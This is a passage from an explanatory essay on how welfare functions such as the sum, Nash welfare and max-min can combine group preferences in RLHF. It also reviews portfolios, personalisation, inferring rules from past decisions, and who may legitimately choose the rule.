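Suppose the target is a reward of at least 0.45 for each group, P, Q and R are the only policies available, and we ignore the KL penalty. The first round uses equal weights and selects P, with rewards of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). The closest point that meets the target is (0.9, 0.8, 0.45), so the next round puts all the weight on group C and selects R. The average over the two rounds is (0.7, 0.65, 0.3). Only C is still below the target, so the method keeps selecting R. After eight rounds, the average is about (0.55, 0.54, 0.45), which meets the target.

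An equal mixture of Q and R would have given (0.6, 0.55, 0.45), which is better for A and B and no worse for C. The method did not find it because it treats every point in the target set as equally acceptable. The developer therefore has to set c close to the best achievable value, which is usually unknown beforehand. Xiong and Singh prove that, for max-min with m entries, if c is off by ε, the lowest entry of a policy as close as possible to the set is at most (√m + 1)ε below the best possible. With three groups, that is about 2.7ε.

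Training a language model in every round would be expensive. In their experiments, Xiong and Singh instead trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2 for each objective and combined the versions when generating answers:

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ × … × π_m(y|x)^w_m.

In theory, this is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards when the weights add up to 1. The developer can then try another welfare function without retraining the models.

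The results were good but uneven. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights and p = 0.5, the final distance from the target set was 0.015, compared with 0.078 for averaging the models' parameters and 1.314 for training directly on the combined reward. Direct training was handicapped because the p-mean can't handle negative rewards. Xiong and Singh replaced them with zero, which may have left training with no signal about how to improve them. For harmlessness and humour, the advantage over fixed weights was often tiny, and at one of five weightings fixed weights did slightly better.

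Xiong and Singh also report better performance than MaxMin-RLHF, but their results are mixed. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 under projection and −0.135 under MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, it was 1.097 under projection and 1.146 under MaxMin-RLHF, so MaxMin-RLHF did better by the max-min standard. In a further test with two groups, projection got closer to the targets than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten settings. The groups in that test were different formulas for combining the same objectives and did not represent actual people.

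### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to optimise

Zhong and colleagues, like Xiong and Singh, apply the welfare function to average rewards. Fan and colleagues prove that applying Nash welfare to each outcome instead is computationally hard, even in small problems where nothing happens by chance.

Their proof uses the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently. Suppose a system's action at each step is to choose who gets the next item, and each person's reward is the total value of what they receive. A policy that maximises Nash welfare at the end then finds the division with the highest geometric mean of those totals. Earlier work had shown that finding this division is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the best answer unless P = NP.

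Nash welfare of the average rewards is much easier to maximise. The system can then in effect split an item by giving each of two people a 50% chance of getting it.

This difficulty needn't arise in standard RLHF, where the run ends after a single answer. A developer can calculate the Nash welfare of each answer's reward vector and use it as an ordinary score. The difficulty does arise when a model makes many decisions for the same people and fairness depends on each person's total reward. The policy then also needs a memory. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To treat them fairly, it has to remember who got their favourite in previous weeks.

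Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of each person's rewards and chooses actions by the estimated welfare of the final totals. It did better than weighted sums in two simulated environments. They prove that it converges, though the hardness result means no efficient method can always find the best policy.

### Who ends up worse off than under random choice?

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared rules on real people's preferences without training a language model for each rule. They used 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, each of whom had made at least 20 comparisons. They represented the answers by 15 interpretable features and fitted a separate set of preferences for each person. They then calculated each person's welfare under each rule, relative to a model that chose between two answers at random.

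The utilitarian rule, pooled RLHF and the strategyproof lottery each left some people worse off than random choice would have, though the lottery spread welfare more evenly than the other two. These results assume that both people and models choose almost deterministically. When choices are noisier, the gap between the best-off and worst-off people narrows.

A floor at the level of random choice removes this harm, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further rise in a floor lowers average welfare by at least as much as an equal rise before it. Max-min sets the highest floor that everyone can reach at once, so it lowers average welfare more than any other common floor. A few people account for most of this loss. If one of them left the data, their floor would no longer constrain the model and everyone else would benefit.

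This is better evidence about people than the tests with GPT-4 as annotator, but it is weaker evidence about language models because nobody trained one and welfare is calculated entirely from the fitted linear preferences. The guarantees apply to a real model only if training adjusts a final linear layer and leaves the model's internal representation of answers unchanged.

The fitted preferences are also imprecise. Based on an average of 57 comparisons per person, they predicted 74.5% of the choices the researchers had held back. Letting preferences depend on squares of the features raised this to 77.3%, though the predicted probabilities became less accurate. The two versions' estimates of each person's welfare had a correlation of 0.79.

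It is especially hard to identify the few people whose inclusion makes everyone else worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues split the data randomly in half and used each half to estimate how each person's inclusion affects everyone else. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Some people may have looked unusual because of a few odd labels. In that case, a floor would make everyone else worse off to prevent a harm that was partly an estimation error.

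### Measuring the gain, and the tests still to be done

The lowest group's score can understate or overstate the gains from max-min training, although it seems the natural measure to report. Suppose two groups have scores of 40% and 45%, and training raises the first to 60% without changing the second. The lowest score rises by only 5 points, even though the first group gained 20. Selecting among models by this score can instead inflate it. If a developer tests 20 equally good models with a standard error of 3 points and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 5.6 points too high on average.

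*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found both problems in experiments that optimised prompts without training. On a dataset of online comments, the gain for the worst group was within the range of chance. On a test of toxicity in several languages, the lowest score did not reflect an improvement for Amharic. Four improvements for particular groups did not carry over to either of two other models. The paper recommends reporting the gain for the group that was worst off at the start and the gain that selection alone would produce. The same checks would make sense for trained policies.

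The experiments so far also haven't combined realistic people with realistic models trained on these rules. Chakraborty and colleagues and Xiong and Singh trained models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, using simulated annotators or ready-made reward models. Zhong and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used small simulations, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people but didn't train a model. Ding and colleagues trained policies in 2026, but they used their welfare function to choose which labels to collect, not as the training objective.

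More recent work describes a similar situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the choice of rule more explicit, but notes that some of this work is still in preprint and not yet settled practice. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that learning from averaged preferences disadvantages minorities, but leaves studying datasets from deployed systems and what happens after deployment to future work.

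We don't yet know how much the choice of welfare function would change a large model's behaviour when groups of real people want incompatible things. The most useful missing experiment would keep the group rewards fixed, change only the welfare function, and ask members of each group to judge the resulting models. Williams came fairly close with MORLAIF, but it combined rewards for principles rather than for groups of people.

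## Can the choice of a welfare function be postponed or avoided?

A developer who doesn't know how much the welfare function matters may prefer not to choose one. Researchers have developed three ways to postpone the choice or pass it to someone else: preparing a few policies that do well under a family of welfare functions, giving different people different policies, and inferring the welfare function from decisions people have already made.

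### A few policies for every p

People who accept the p-means can still disagree about p, which runs from 1 (the average) down to minus infinity (max-min). In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues leave p open and look for a portfolio, a small set of policies. For every p in this range, at least one policy in the portfolio must reach a chosen fraction α of the highest p-mean that any available policy achieves.

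In the three-policy example, one policy can be enough. The table gives each policy's p-mean as a percentage of the best of the three.

| p | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| 0 (Nash) | 75% | 100% | 91% |
| −4 | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Minus infinity (max-min) | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Q never falls below 80%. Someone who wants the highest average would give up 6% by accepting Q, and someone who wants to protect the worst-off group would give up 20%. If both find these losses acceptable, they can choose Q without agreeing about p.

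R passes the same test, with a low of 83%, although groups A and B are both better off under Q. These p-means weight each group equally, as Kim and colleagues' do. With population weights, Q still never falls below 80%, but R falls to 63% at p = 1. Q therefore looks safer for a developer who is unsure about both the weights and p.

With many policies, nobody can check every p by hand. Kim and colleagues' algorithm relies on the fact that a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises, so the best achievable value never falls either. Suppose a policy's value at some low p is at least α times the best value at some higher p. Then the policy achieves at least α times the best value at every p in between, because its own value is no lower than at the low p and the best value is no higher than at the high p.

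The algorithm works upwards through the range:

1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of groups. The best policy here is also good enough for every lower p, including max-min.
2. Find the best policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search for a higher p up to which this policy is good enough. The search keeps a lower limit a, which starts at the current p, and an upper limit b, which starts at 1. If the policy's value at a is at least α times the best value at b, the search ends at b. Otherwise, it tries the midpoint. If the policy's value at a is at least √α times the best value at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new a, and if not, it becomes the new b.
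4. Move to the p where the search ended and repeat from step 2, stopping when p reaches 1.

With α = 0.9, the algorithm starts the three-policy example at p = −10.4 and selects R. The search ends at p = −0.43, where Q is best, and Q meets the 0.9 threshold from there to p = 1. The portfolio therefore contains R and Q. It leaves out P, the favourite of 90% of users, because Q reaches 94% of P's average when the groups count equally. With population weights, Q reaches only 81% of P's average, so a committee that wanted to count people equally would prefer P and not find it in the portfolio.

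The √α test limits the size of the portfolio. Each search, except possibly the last, ends at a p where the best value is at least 1/√α times what it was before, but over the whole range the best value can grow by a factor of at most κ = U/L, where U and L are the largest and smallest possible rewards. The number of policies is therefore at most of order ln κ / ln(1/α), however many groups there are. Rewards between 0.1 and 0.9 give κ = 9, and with α = 0.9 the proof gives a limit of a little over 40 policies, far more than the two needed here.

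Percentages of the best value are meaningful only if the reward scale has a meaningful zero. If the developer adds 2 to every reward, nobody's preferences change, but the share of the best value that P alone reaches for every p rises from at least 20% to at least 84%. A developer whose reward models have an arbitrary zero could make almost any policy look good enough by adding a constant.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends weekly voice messages about maternal and child health. Health workers can also phone a limited number of participants each week to keep them engaged, and a policy decides whom they call. The researchers used data on 2,100 participants over 12 weekly steps. They started with 200 policies, each trained on a reward function with its own priorities, such as favouring older or poorer participants.

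With one policy, the algorithm's portfolio reached 92.4% of the best value at the least favourable p. With two policies it reached 98.2%, and with seven it reached 100% after rounding. Seven policies drawn at random reached only 66.7%. These percentages compare each portfolio with the best of the 200 candidates, so they don't show whether a better policy was missing from the list.

Finding the seven policies required solving for the best policy 69 times. This took little compute because the candidates already existed, but for a language model each solution could mean another training run. A simpler version, which repeatedly tests the middle of whichever interval seems worst covered, reached 99.0% with seven solutions but has no guarantee.

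A portfolio of three policies let the charity's staff compare what each would do for different age and education groups. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, write that portfolios spare decision-makers from committing to a single, arbitrary definition of social welfare "in advance". That seems accurate, but the staff still have to pick one of the three policies, and by picking one they decide how much weight to give one group's gains relative to another's, even if they never explicitly choose a value of p.

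### Different policies for different people

The dispute about p arises because everyone has to get the same policy. If groups A and B get P while C gets R, the rewards are (0.9, 0.8, 0.5). No group does better under any of the three shared policies, so every p-mean ranks this arrangement at least as high as each of them, and nobody has to choose p.

Brodkey and colleagues give a starker example. Two kinds of user are equally common, and each values one of two answers at 1 and the other at 0, but they prefer opposite answers. Every shared policy has an average utility of 0.5, including one that picks answers at random. Giving each user their favourite raises the average to 1. A better welfare function could not achieve this, because it would only change which shared policy is chosen.

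Training a separate model for every user would be far too expensive. An early way round this came from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They fine-tune one copy of a model for each reward and then average the copies' parameters,

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N,

where θᵢ stands for the parameters of the copy trained on reward i, and the λ's are non-negative and add up to 1. A user who wants something between two rewards gets a blend, and changing the blend requires no further training.

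Averaging works here because all the copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it; it doesn't work for networks trained separately from scratch. Rame and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The blends performed nearly the same as models trained separately for each weighting, slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. The theory covers only users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, and it assumes that the blends are Pareto-optimal, which the researchers could prove only approximately and in a simplified setting.

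Later methods build the adjustment into a single model or learn it from the user. Vamplew and colleagues describe one system that takes the weights as an input. They also describe an agent that watches a person's reactions, apologises if the person seems displeased, and switches to a policy that fits its revised estimate of what they want. In simulated control tasks, Kalra and colleagues' method can adjust to a new user after any number of comparisons, whereas an earlier method needed a fixed number.

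A developer who doesn't know what each user wants can still avoid a single compromise. Shapira and colleagues describe learning a collection of reward functions in which, for any two answers, the share of functions that rank one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer can train a policy on each function, then either draw a policy at random or show the user several answers. Drawing at random is itself a rule for combining preferences. Like the lottery over labellers, it gives no extra weight to people who care more. Showing several answers instead leaves the choice to the user, who then has more to read.

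### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Developers often know little about a user beyond which groups the user belongs to. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can train one policy for each. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home may belong to three groups, and she gets only one answer. Training a policy for every combination of K groups could take 2^K policies, which is over a million for 20 groups, and most combinations would have very little data.

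Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids choosing a welfare function. For a prompt with m candidate answers, it keeps one probability distribution over the answers for each group, and gives each user a weighted mix of the distributions for their groups. Each person in the training data makes one comparison, which updates the distributions of all the groups they belong to. A group's distribution gains weight when the comparisons suggest it would do better than the current mix. The final policy is the average of the policies from every round.

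The guarantee holds for all the groups at once. With high probability, no fixed distribution over answers beats the policy by more than a small margin in comparisons averaged over a group's members. Apart from a constant and a very slowly growing term, that margin is at most

√[(m − 1)(1 + τ + log(K/δ)) / (T · s)],

where τ is the largest KL divergence allowed from the starting distribution, T is the number of comparisons, s is the group's share of the population, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. This assumes that one answer in each comparison comes from the current policy. Adding groups costs little, because K appears only inside a logarithm. Small groups cost more. A group with 1% of the population needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%.

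If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a common β, each group's distortion approaches a value no greater than the factor that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. At β = 5 the factor is 2.5, so a group might still get only about 40% of what its own best distribution would give it. The guarantee is much stronger if a group's members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, in which case the group's distortion approaches 1.

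A policy can meet a guarantee for every group without meeting it for the whole population. Suppose X, Y and Z are equally common types of user who all want the same answer, and one group consists of X and Y and another of Y and Z. A policy that satisfies only Y gives each group half of what it could have, but it gives the population only a third, because Y counts towards both groups. Developers can guard against this by adding a group that contains everybody.

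Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment compared GLHF with Nash learning, using ratings from 3,369 people in six overlapping groups: everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their own coffee expertise between 1 and 4, parents, and people who work from home. The researchers report a distortion of 1.08 for GLHF, 1.28 for Nash learning, and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. For the worst-served group, using Nash learning to learn one policy for everyone was therefore worse than serving coffee at random.

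The researchers chose the groups by judgment, partly because these groups' tastes differed from the majority's, which favours a method that can treat groups differently. They also assumed that one step on the rating scale is worth the same to everybody. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of various backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The figures in that study were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. Neither study trained a language model, and choosing from a list of four or six items is much simpler than writing an answer.

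### What people can't choose only for themselves

Personalisation suits a choice like coffee, which affects only the drinker, but many of a model's answers affect people other than the user. If landlords get a model tuned to their preference for threatening letters, it harms their tenants.

Suppose A and B get P and C gets R, but what the model writes for A and B harms C, so that C's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The rewards are now (0.9, 0.8, 0.2). The average is still highest under this arrangement, but Nash welfare is higher if everyone gets Q, and max-min welfare is highest if everyone gets R. The choice of welfare function therefore changes the outcome again, as it did before personalisation.

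Some outputs have to be the same for everyone they affect. A health agency that uses a model to draft its official advice has to publish one version, and a household that lets an assistant plan a shared dinner needs one menu.

Even when an answer affects only the user, a developer may not want to give everyone what they like. Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models could reinforce people's biases and worsen polarisation, and they endorse "personalization within bounds". They suggest that models fine-tuned on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds.

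Such bounds have to apply to everyone, because a rule against helping people build weapons achieves nothing if the people who want weapons can switch it off. But people will disagree about where a common limit belongs, and the developer wanted a welfare function to settle that kind of disagreement. GLHF also imposes a common limit by requiring every group's distribution to stay within the same KL divergence of the same starting distribution. This limit restricts a group more if the starting model rarely gives the answers that group's members like.

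Personalisation gives users some control, but the developer still decides which options they have. A slider between completeness and factual accuracy does not help someone who wants summaries that take their religion seriously. GLHF's guarantees cover only groups that the developer lists before training, and they require data on who belongs to each group. The coffee experiment excluded people who had not reported their age or gender from the corresponding groups. Users who would rather not tell a chatbot such things may get a policy that fits them less well. Whether developers have a right to make these decisions is a separate question.

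### Learning the rule from past decisions

If one policy must serve everybody, a developer might look for a welfare function that people experienced in deciding for others already use. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools was better for medically vulnerable people but probably much worse for pupils and parents. If the officials were roughly maximising some welfare function, a developer should be able to infer it from their decisions.

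Pardeshi and colleagues assume that it is a p-mean M(**u**) with a weight for each of d people, where the vector **u** lists an option's utilities for them. The task is to find p and, unless the researcher already knows them, the weights. The data consist of the utility vector for each option, together with either a welfare score from the decision-maker or a record of which option they preferred in each pair. One version of the method assumes that

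Pr(**u** preferred to **v**) = σ(τ · (log M(**u**) − log M(**v**))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to the decision-maker. τ measures how reliably they follow their own welfare function. The algorithm tries many values of p, fits the weights for each by gradient descent, and keeps the combination that best explains the data.

If the decision-maker never errs, the number of comparisons needed grows with log d when the researcher knows the weights, and with d log d otherwise. Going from 10 people to 100 then doubles the number in the first case and multiplies it by 20 in the second. A few decisions will rarely determine both p and the weights. For example, a committee that picks P over Q and R might be maximising the average with equal weights or Nash welfare with population weights, and only its decisions about other policies could show which.

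The experiments used data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food to hundreds of organisations. Earlier researchers had estimated utility functions for 18 of the people involved, including donors, volunteers, recipients and staff. But Pardeshi and colleagues simulated the decisions. They picked a value of p and random weights, generated noisy judgments from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover p and the weights. It generally did better with more data and less noise.

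The estimates of p were less stable when the true value was negative, probably because changing a negative p has less effect on the predictions. This is a drawback because negative values are the ones that give strong priority to the worst off. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a welfare function when one exists, but whether real officials or charities follow one is still unknown.

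Even a perfect fit only describes what decision-makers did, and they may have acted on false beliefs. Suppose a committee follows max-min but picks P over Q and R because it wrongly thinks that P gives group C a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.1. A researcher who fits a welfare function using the correct rewards will conclude that the committee cares mostly about the average. If a model is trained on that function, C will keep getting low rewards even after everyone has learned the true figure. The researcher can draw the same wrong conclusion if a law or a tight budget forced the committee to choose P.

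The fitted function also reproduces the committee's view of whose interests count. If its members ignored C for years, the best fit will give C a weight near zero, and anyone missing from the utility vectors gets no weight at all. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitating decision-makers could raise ethical questions if the model is wrong, but think restricting the model to weighted p-means reduces this risk, because reasonable axioms support that family. The restriction excludes some perverse rules, such as one that counts someone's gain as a loss. But it allows any non-negative weights, including zero for C, and values of p above 1, which favour whoever is already best off.

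One proposal is to imitate decision-makers who were "successful". But we can't call a pandemic policy successful without already having a view on how to weigh the people it helped against the people it hurt. Health officials also had a public mandate for their decisions, which a developer does not acquire by copying their weights.

The method seems better suited to examining past decisions than to making new ones. If an agency says that it puts the worst off first, but the best fit has p close to 1 or almost no weight on one group, people can reasonably ask the agency to explain. The explanation may be a mistaken forecast or a legal constraint, which people could not have learned from the fitted function.

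## Who may legitimately choose the welfare function?

Voters can remove a government if they disagree with its health officials, but they can't remove a developer that chooses between P, Q and R. Even if the developer adopts a good welfare function, it may have had no right to choose it for everyone else.

A welfare function is correct if the moral case for it is better than the case for its rivals. The choice of a function is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the decision, including those who think it mistaken. For example, citizens can have a duty to obey a foolish tax law that parliament passed, even though an economist would have no right to impose a better one. Similarly, even if Q is the best of the three policies, a developer who picks it in secret gives the groups no more say than one who picks P in secret.

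*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that multi-objective reinforcement learning "preserves trade-offs but not legitimacy". A vector reward shows the developer what group C would lose under P, but doesn't give the developer the right to decide that C should lose it.

### Every rule chooses itself

Suppose the developer tries to choose neutrally between the sum, Nash welfare and max-min by judging each rule by its results. The sum leads to policy P, Nash welfare to Q and max-min to R. Comparing the rules therefore means comparing the three policies again, which requires a welfare function.

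| Function used as the judge | The sum, which gives P | Nash, which gives Q | Max-min, which gives R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | The sum |
| Nash | 0.416 | 0.552 | 0.500 | Nash |
| Max-min | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Max-min |

Max-min picks the policy with the highest minimum utility across groups, so no other rule can pick a policy with a higher one. Likewise, the policy that maximises any welfare function scores at least as high on that function as a policy chosen by any other rule. That score is therefore no evidence in the function's favour. A third function can't settle a dispute between two others, because somebody has to choose the third.

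Voting has the same problem. If people vote for whichever function serves their own group best, 90% of users back the sum and P wins. If each group has a veto instead, the first policy stays permanently, because any change makes some group worse off. Majority rule favours the large groups and a veto favours whoever likes the current policy, so choosing between these rules also favours some groups over others.

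### Agreement among people who disagree

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find principles for AI that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about values, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it in. Because reasonable people differ about values, even someone who had found the true theory couldn't prove it to everyone else and would end up imposing it. Two of Gabriel's suggestions for finding fair principles come from John Rawls.

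In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society and their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expected people in this position to want AI that is safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. He also thought they might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

The veil removes self-interest, but people behind it can still disagree about risk, as Harsanyi and Rawls did. Harsanyi's reasoning leads to P and Rawls's to R. A moderately cautious person who ranks gambles by their geometric mean picks Q if they are equally likely to end up in any group, but P if their chances match the groups' sizes. Whoever designs the thought experiment decides what the choosers know and how cautious they are, and those decisions largely determine the welfare function.

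Hypothetical agreement also doesn't bind people the way actual agreement does. Members of group C can reply that they never stood behind a veil or accepted anything. The veil might work better as a test of fairness that real people apply to a proposal before they vote on it.

The other suggestion is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. A utilitarian and a devout Catholic might agree that a model should never help a torturer. Gabriel thought human rights were a promising candidate for such a consensus worldwide.

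The overlap on welfare functions is likely to be small, but even a small consensus narrows the dispute. All three groups can agree to discard the earlier policy with rewards of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), since Q is at least as good for everybody. They might also agree on a minimum reward, and a floor of 0.3 would rule out P. Agreement on a word such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about which rule to use, because people who defend the sum, Nash and max-min can all call their rule fair.

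### Fair processes and the people who run them

Gabriel's later work puts more weight on the process itself. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he criticises the views that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. He thinks both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither gives enough weight to the need to justify the system to the people it affects. He and Geoff Keeling of Google propose aligning AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. Members of group C could then ask why the developer uses a particular welfare function and get an answer that doesn't require them to share the developer's morality.

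*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours setting the principles through fair social deliberation whose results people actively endorse. It allows the principles to vary somewhat with local customs.

In a personal essay, Daniel Bashir calls Gabriel's focus on procedures reasonable but objects that Gabriel largely leaves out who controls them. Control matters because a company can consult people openly and courteously while setting the agenda itself.

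In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) doubts that any real institution can be completely fair in this sense, because people with more power, expertise and information will always have more influence. He adds that agreeing on a procedure does not fix other failures. Suppose all three groups accept max-min after a fair process, but C's reward model wrongly gives P a score of 0.6 instead of 0.1. Max-min then picks P, and C fares as badly as it would have under the sum.

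Gabriel and Keeling can answer that their account sets out the principles to aim for, and that a developer who fails to follow them commits a separate wrong. LaCroix himself would keep fair processes as one mechanism among several, alongside audits and ways for affected people to contest decisions. The point about power is harder to answer. A consultation can easily be fairer than letting the developer decide alone, but that doesn't make it legitimate.

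A fair process also has to decide how much each person's claim counts. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, starts from the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and it defends some use of randomness. If C's claim were half as strong as A's and B's together, a lottery could pick P two-thirds of the time and R one-third, which would give C 0.23 on average. Somebody would still have to judge how strong each claim is, which is the same problem as choosing weights.

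### Putting the rule to a vote

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to replace the hidden aggregation inside RLHF with an explicit welfare function designed using social choice theory. They expect this to make the resulting systems fairer and more widely accepted. Social choice theory describes how each voting rule behaves, but people still have to pick one. The paper includes an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options. In the choice discussed in this section, the options are welfare functions.

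| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sum | Nash | Max-min |
| 4 | Sum | Max-min | Nash |
| 9 | Nash | Max-min | Sum |
| 4 | Max-min | Sum | Nash |
| 2 | Max-min | Nash | Sum |

The same ballots can elect any of the three functions, depending on the voting method. Max-min wins the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for Nash and 20 for the sum. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates max-min, which has the fewest first places, and the sum then beats Nash by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head contests, majorities prefer the sum to Nash, Nash to max-min, and max-min to the sum. Ranked pairs breaks this cycle by dropping the narrowest result, the sum's 12–11 win over Nash, so Nash comes first.

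Social choice theory is still useful here because it can show that some voting rules are bad. Conitzer and colleagues warn about clones, options so similar that hardly anyone cares which of them wins. Suppose 48% of voters want the sum and 52% want priority for the worst-off. If the ballot lists max-min and leximin separately and the 52% split evenly between them, the sum wins a plurality vote. A voting rule that is independent of clones would stop whoever writes the ballot from deciding the result this way.

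People could also vote on axioms, or requirements that a decision should meet, and let the axioms determine the rule. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) analyses one such procedure, Voting by Axioms, which Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed in 2023. In Abramowitz and Mattei's version, the decision-maker goes down an ordered list of axioms to the first one that permits only one outcome, and selects that outcome.

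This procedure can choose a policy that violates an axiom higher on the list. Suppose the first axiom is "no group gets less than 0.3" and the second is "choose the highest sum". The first permits both Q and R, so it doesn't decide between them. The second permits only P, so P wins, although it is the only policy that violates the first axiom. Eliminating the policies each axiom rules out before applying the next would avoid this and select Q.

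Another difficulty, which is harder to remove, is that a developer can mislead people about its rule even when the stated rule gives the same result. Suppose a developer uses the sum when that gives every group at least 0.3, and max-min otherwise. In the three-policy example, max-min decides and R wins. If the developer then tells group C that it follows max-min, it misleads them, because it would have followed the sum if P had given C 0.3. Members of C who care only about the result have lost nothing, but the developer has deceived anyone who wanted a commitment to max-min. Abramowitz and Mattei trace such cases to what they call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox, in which a set of axioms can fix the outcome in every case, yet decisions made by the rule that produces those outcomes can violate the axioms.

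They also show that there may be no rule that wins the most acceptance in every case. Suppose three people are judging a developer's choices in two situations. Ann wants P in the first situation and R in the second, and doesn't mind what rule the developer uses to pick them. Ben accepts only a developer who always picks P, and Cal accepts only one who always picks R.

| The developer's rule | Who accepts it in the first situation | Who accepts it in the second |
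|---|---|---|
| Always P | Ann and Ben | Ben |
| Always R | Cal | Ann and Cal |
| P, then R | Ann | Ann |

Always picking P wins the most support in the first situation, and always picking R wins the most in the second. But a developer who switches between P and R loses the support of both Ben and Cal, because each wanted a consistent rule.

If people care only about outcomes, Franz Dietrich proposed a neater solution in 2005. Everyone names a rule, and the group adopts the outcome that most of those rules would select. Suppose 40% of people name the sum, 35% name Nash and 25% name the p-mean with p = −2. The last two rules both select Q, so Q wins with 60%, and nobody has to settle which rule is right. This still relies on counting votes, but it makes use of the agreement that people can reach on a particular case even when they disagree about principles.

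### Should the public decide, or experts?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what would justify giving the people affected a say in the decision, rather than leaving it to experts in ethics. They point out that using RLHF doesn't make a decision democratic, because RLHF is a technique for putting norms into a model, and either experts or the public can supply the norms.

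One argument for democracy is that it produces better results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and large groups can be very accurate. If 1,001 people judge a question independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time.

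Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters are rarely independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires, and that the theorem could also be used to defend a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. This assumption fits badly with the usual reason for choosing democratically, which is that we don't know what the right values are, or even whether there are any.

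One objection that doesn't depend on results is that experts who set an AI's values might gain authority over people who never granted it. Steingrüber and Baum think this objection applies only in limited cases, because authority means being able to give others commands they have reason to obey, and AI systems more often restrict people than command them.

Coercion worries them more. Suppose your AI assistant won't buy meat because of the norms its makers gave it. If you can easily buy meat yourself or use another assistant, nobody is coercing you, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce you by not selling meat. But if that assistant has become the only practical way to shop, its makers are limiting what you can do.

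To get from there to democracy, a defender has to show that AI norms can coerce people, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent or justify the coercion by other means. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. A democratic process needs rules of its own, such as a free and equal vote, which some people may reasonably reject. This "bootstrapping problem", as they call it, is the regress of rules again. And if people agree on very little, their agreement may not be enough to regulate an AI system.

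One way for experts to act under moral uncertainty is to give each moral theory a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value, a rule that the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend. An expert who gives the average a probability of 50%, Nash 30% and max-min 20% would score P at 0.44, Q at 0.53 and R at 0.50, and so choose Q without consulting anyone. However, if the expert wrote the average on a scale ten times as large, P would score 3.14 and Q 3.08, so the expert would choose P. Moral theories need a common scale just as groups do, and expertise hardly helps in choosing one.

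Competition between AI systems could also prevent coercion without a vote, since people could leave a system whose norms they disliked. This works well for users but poorly for other people the system affects. For example, tenants can't switch to another model when their landlord uses a chatbot to write them a threatening letter. The case for giving people a say seems strongest where they can't leave, which includes most people affected by a model they don't use.

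Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on either experts or the public alone may not be enough. For some uses, they favour combining expert judgment with targeted public input, plus safeguards against AI monopolies. They leave it to future research to determine who decides which questions go to experts and which to the public. For welfare functions, part of the division seems fairly clear. Experts can estimate that P gives group C a reward of 0.1 and explain how uncertain that figure is, but their training does not settle whether 0.1 is acceptable.

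### A floor that preferences can't override

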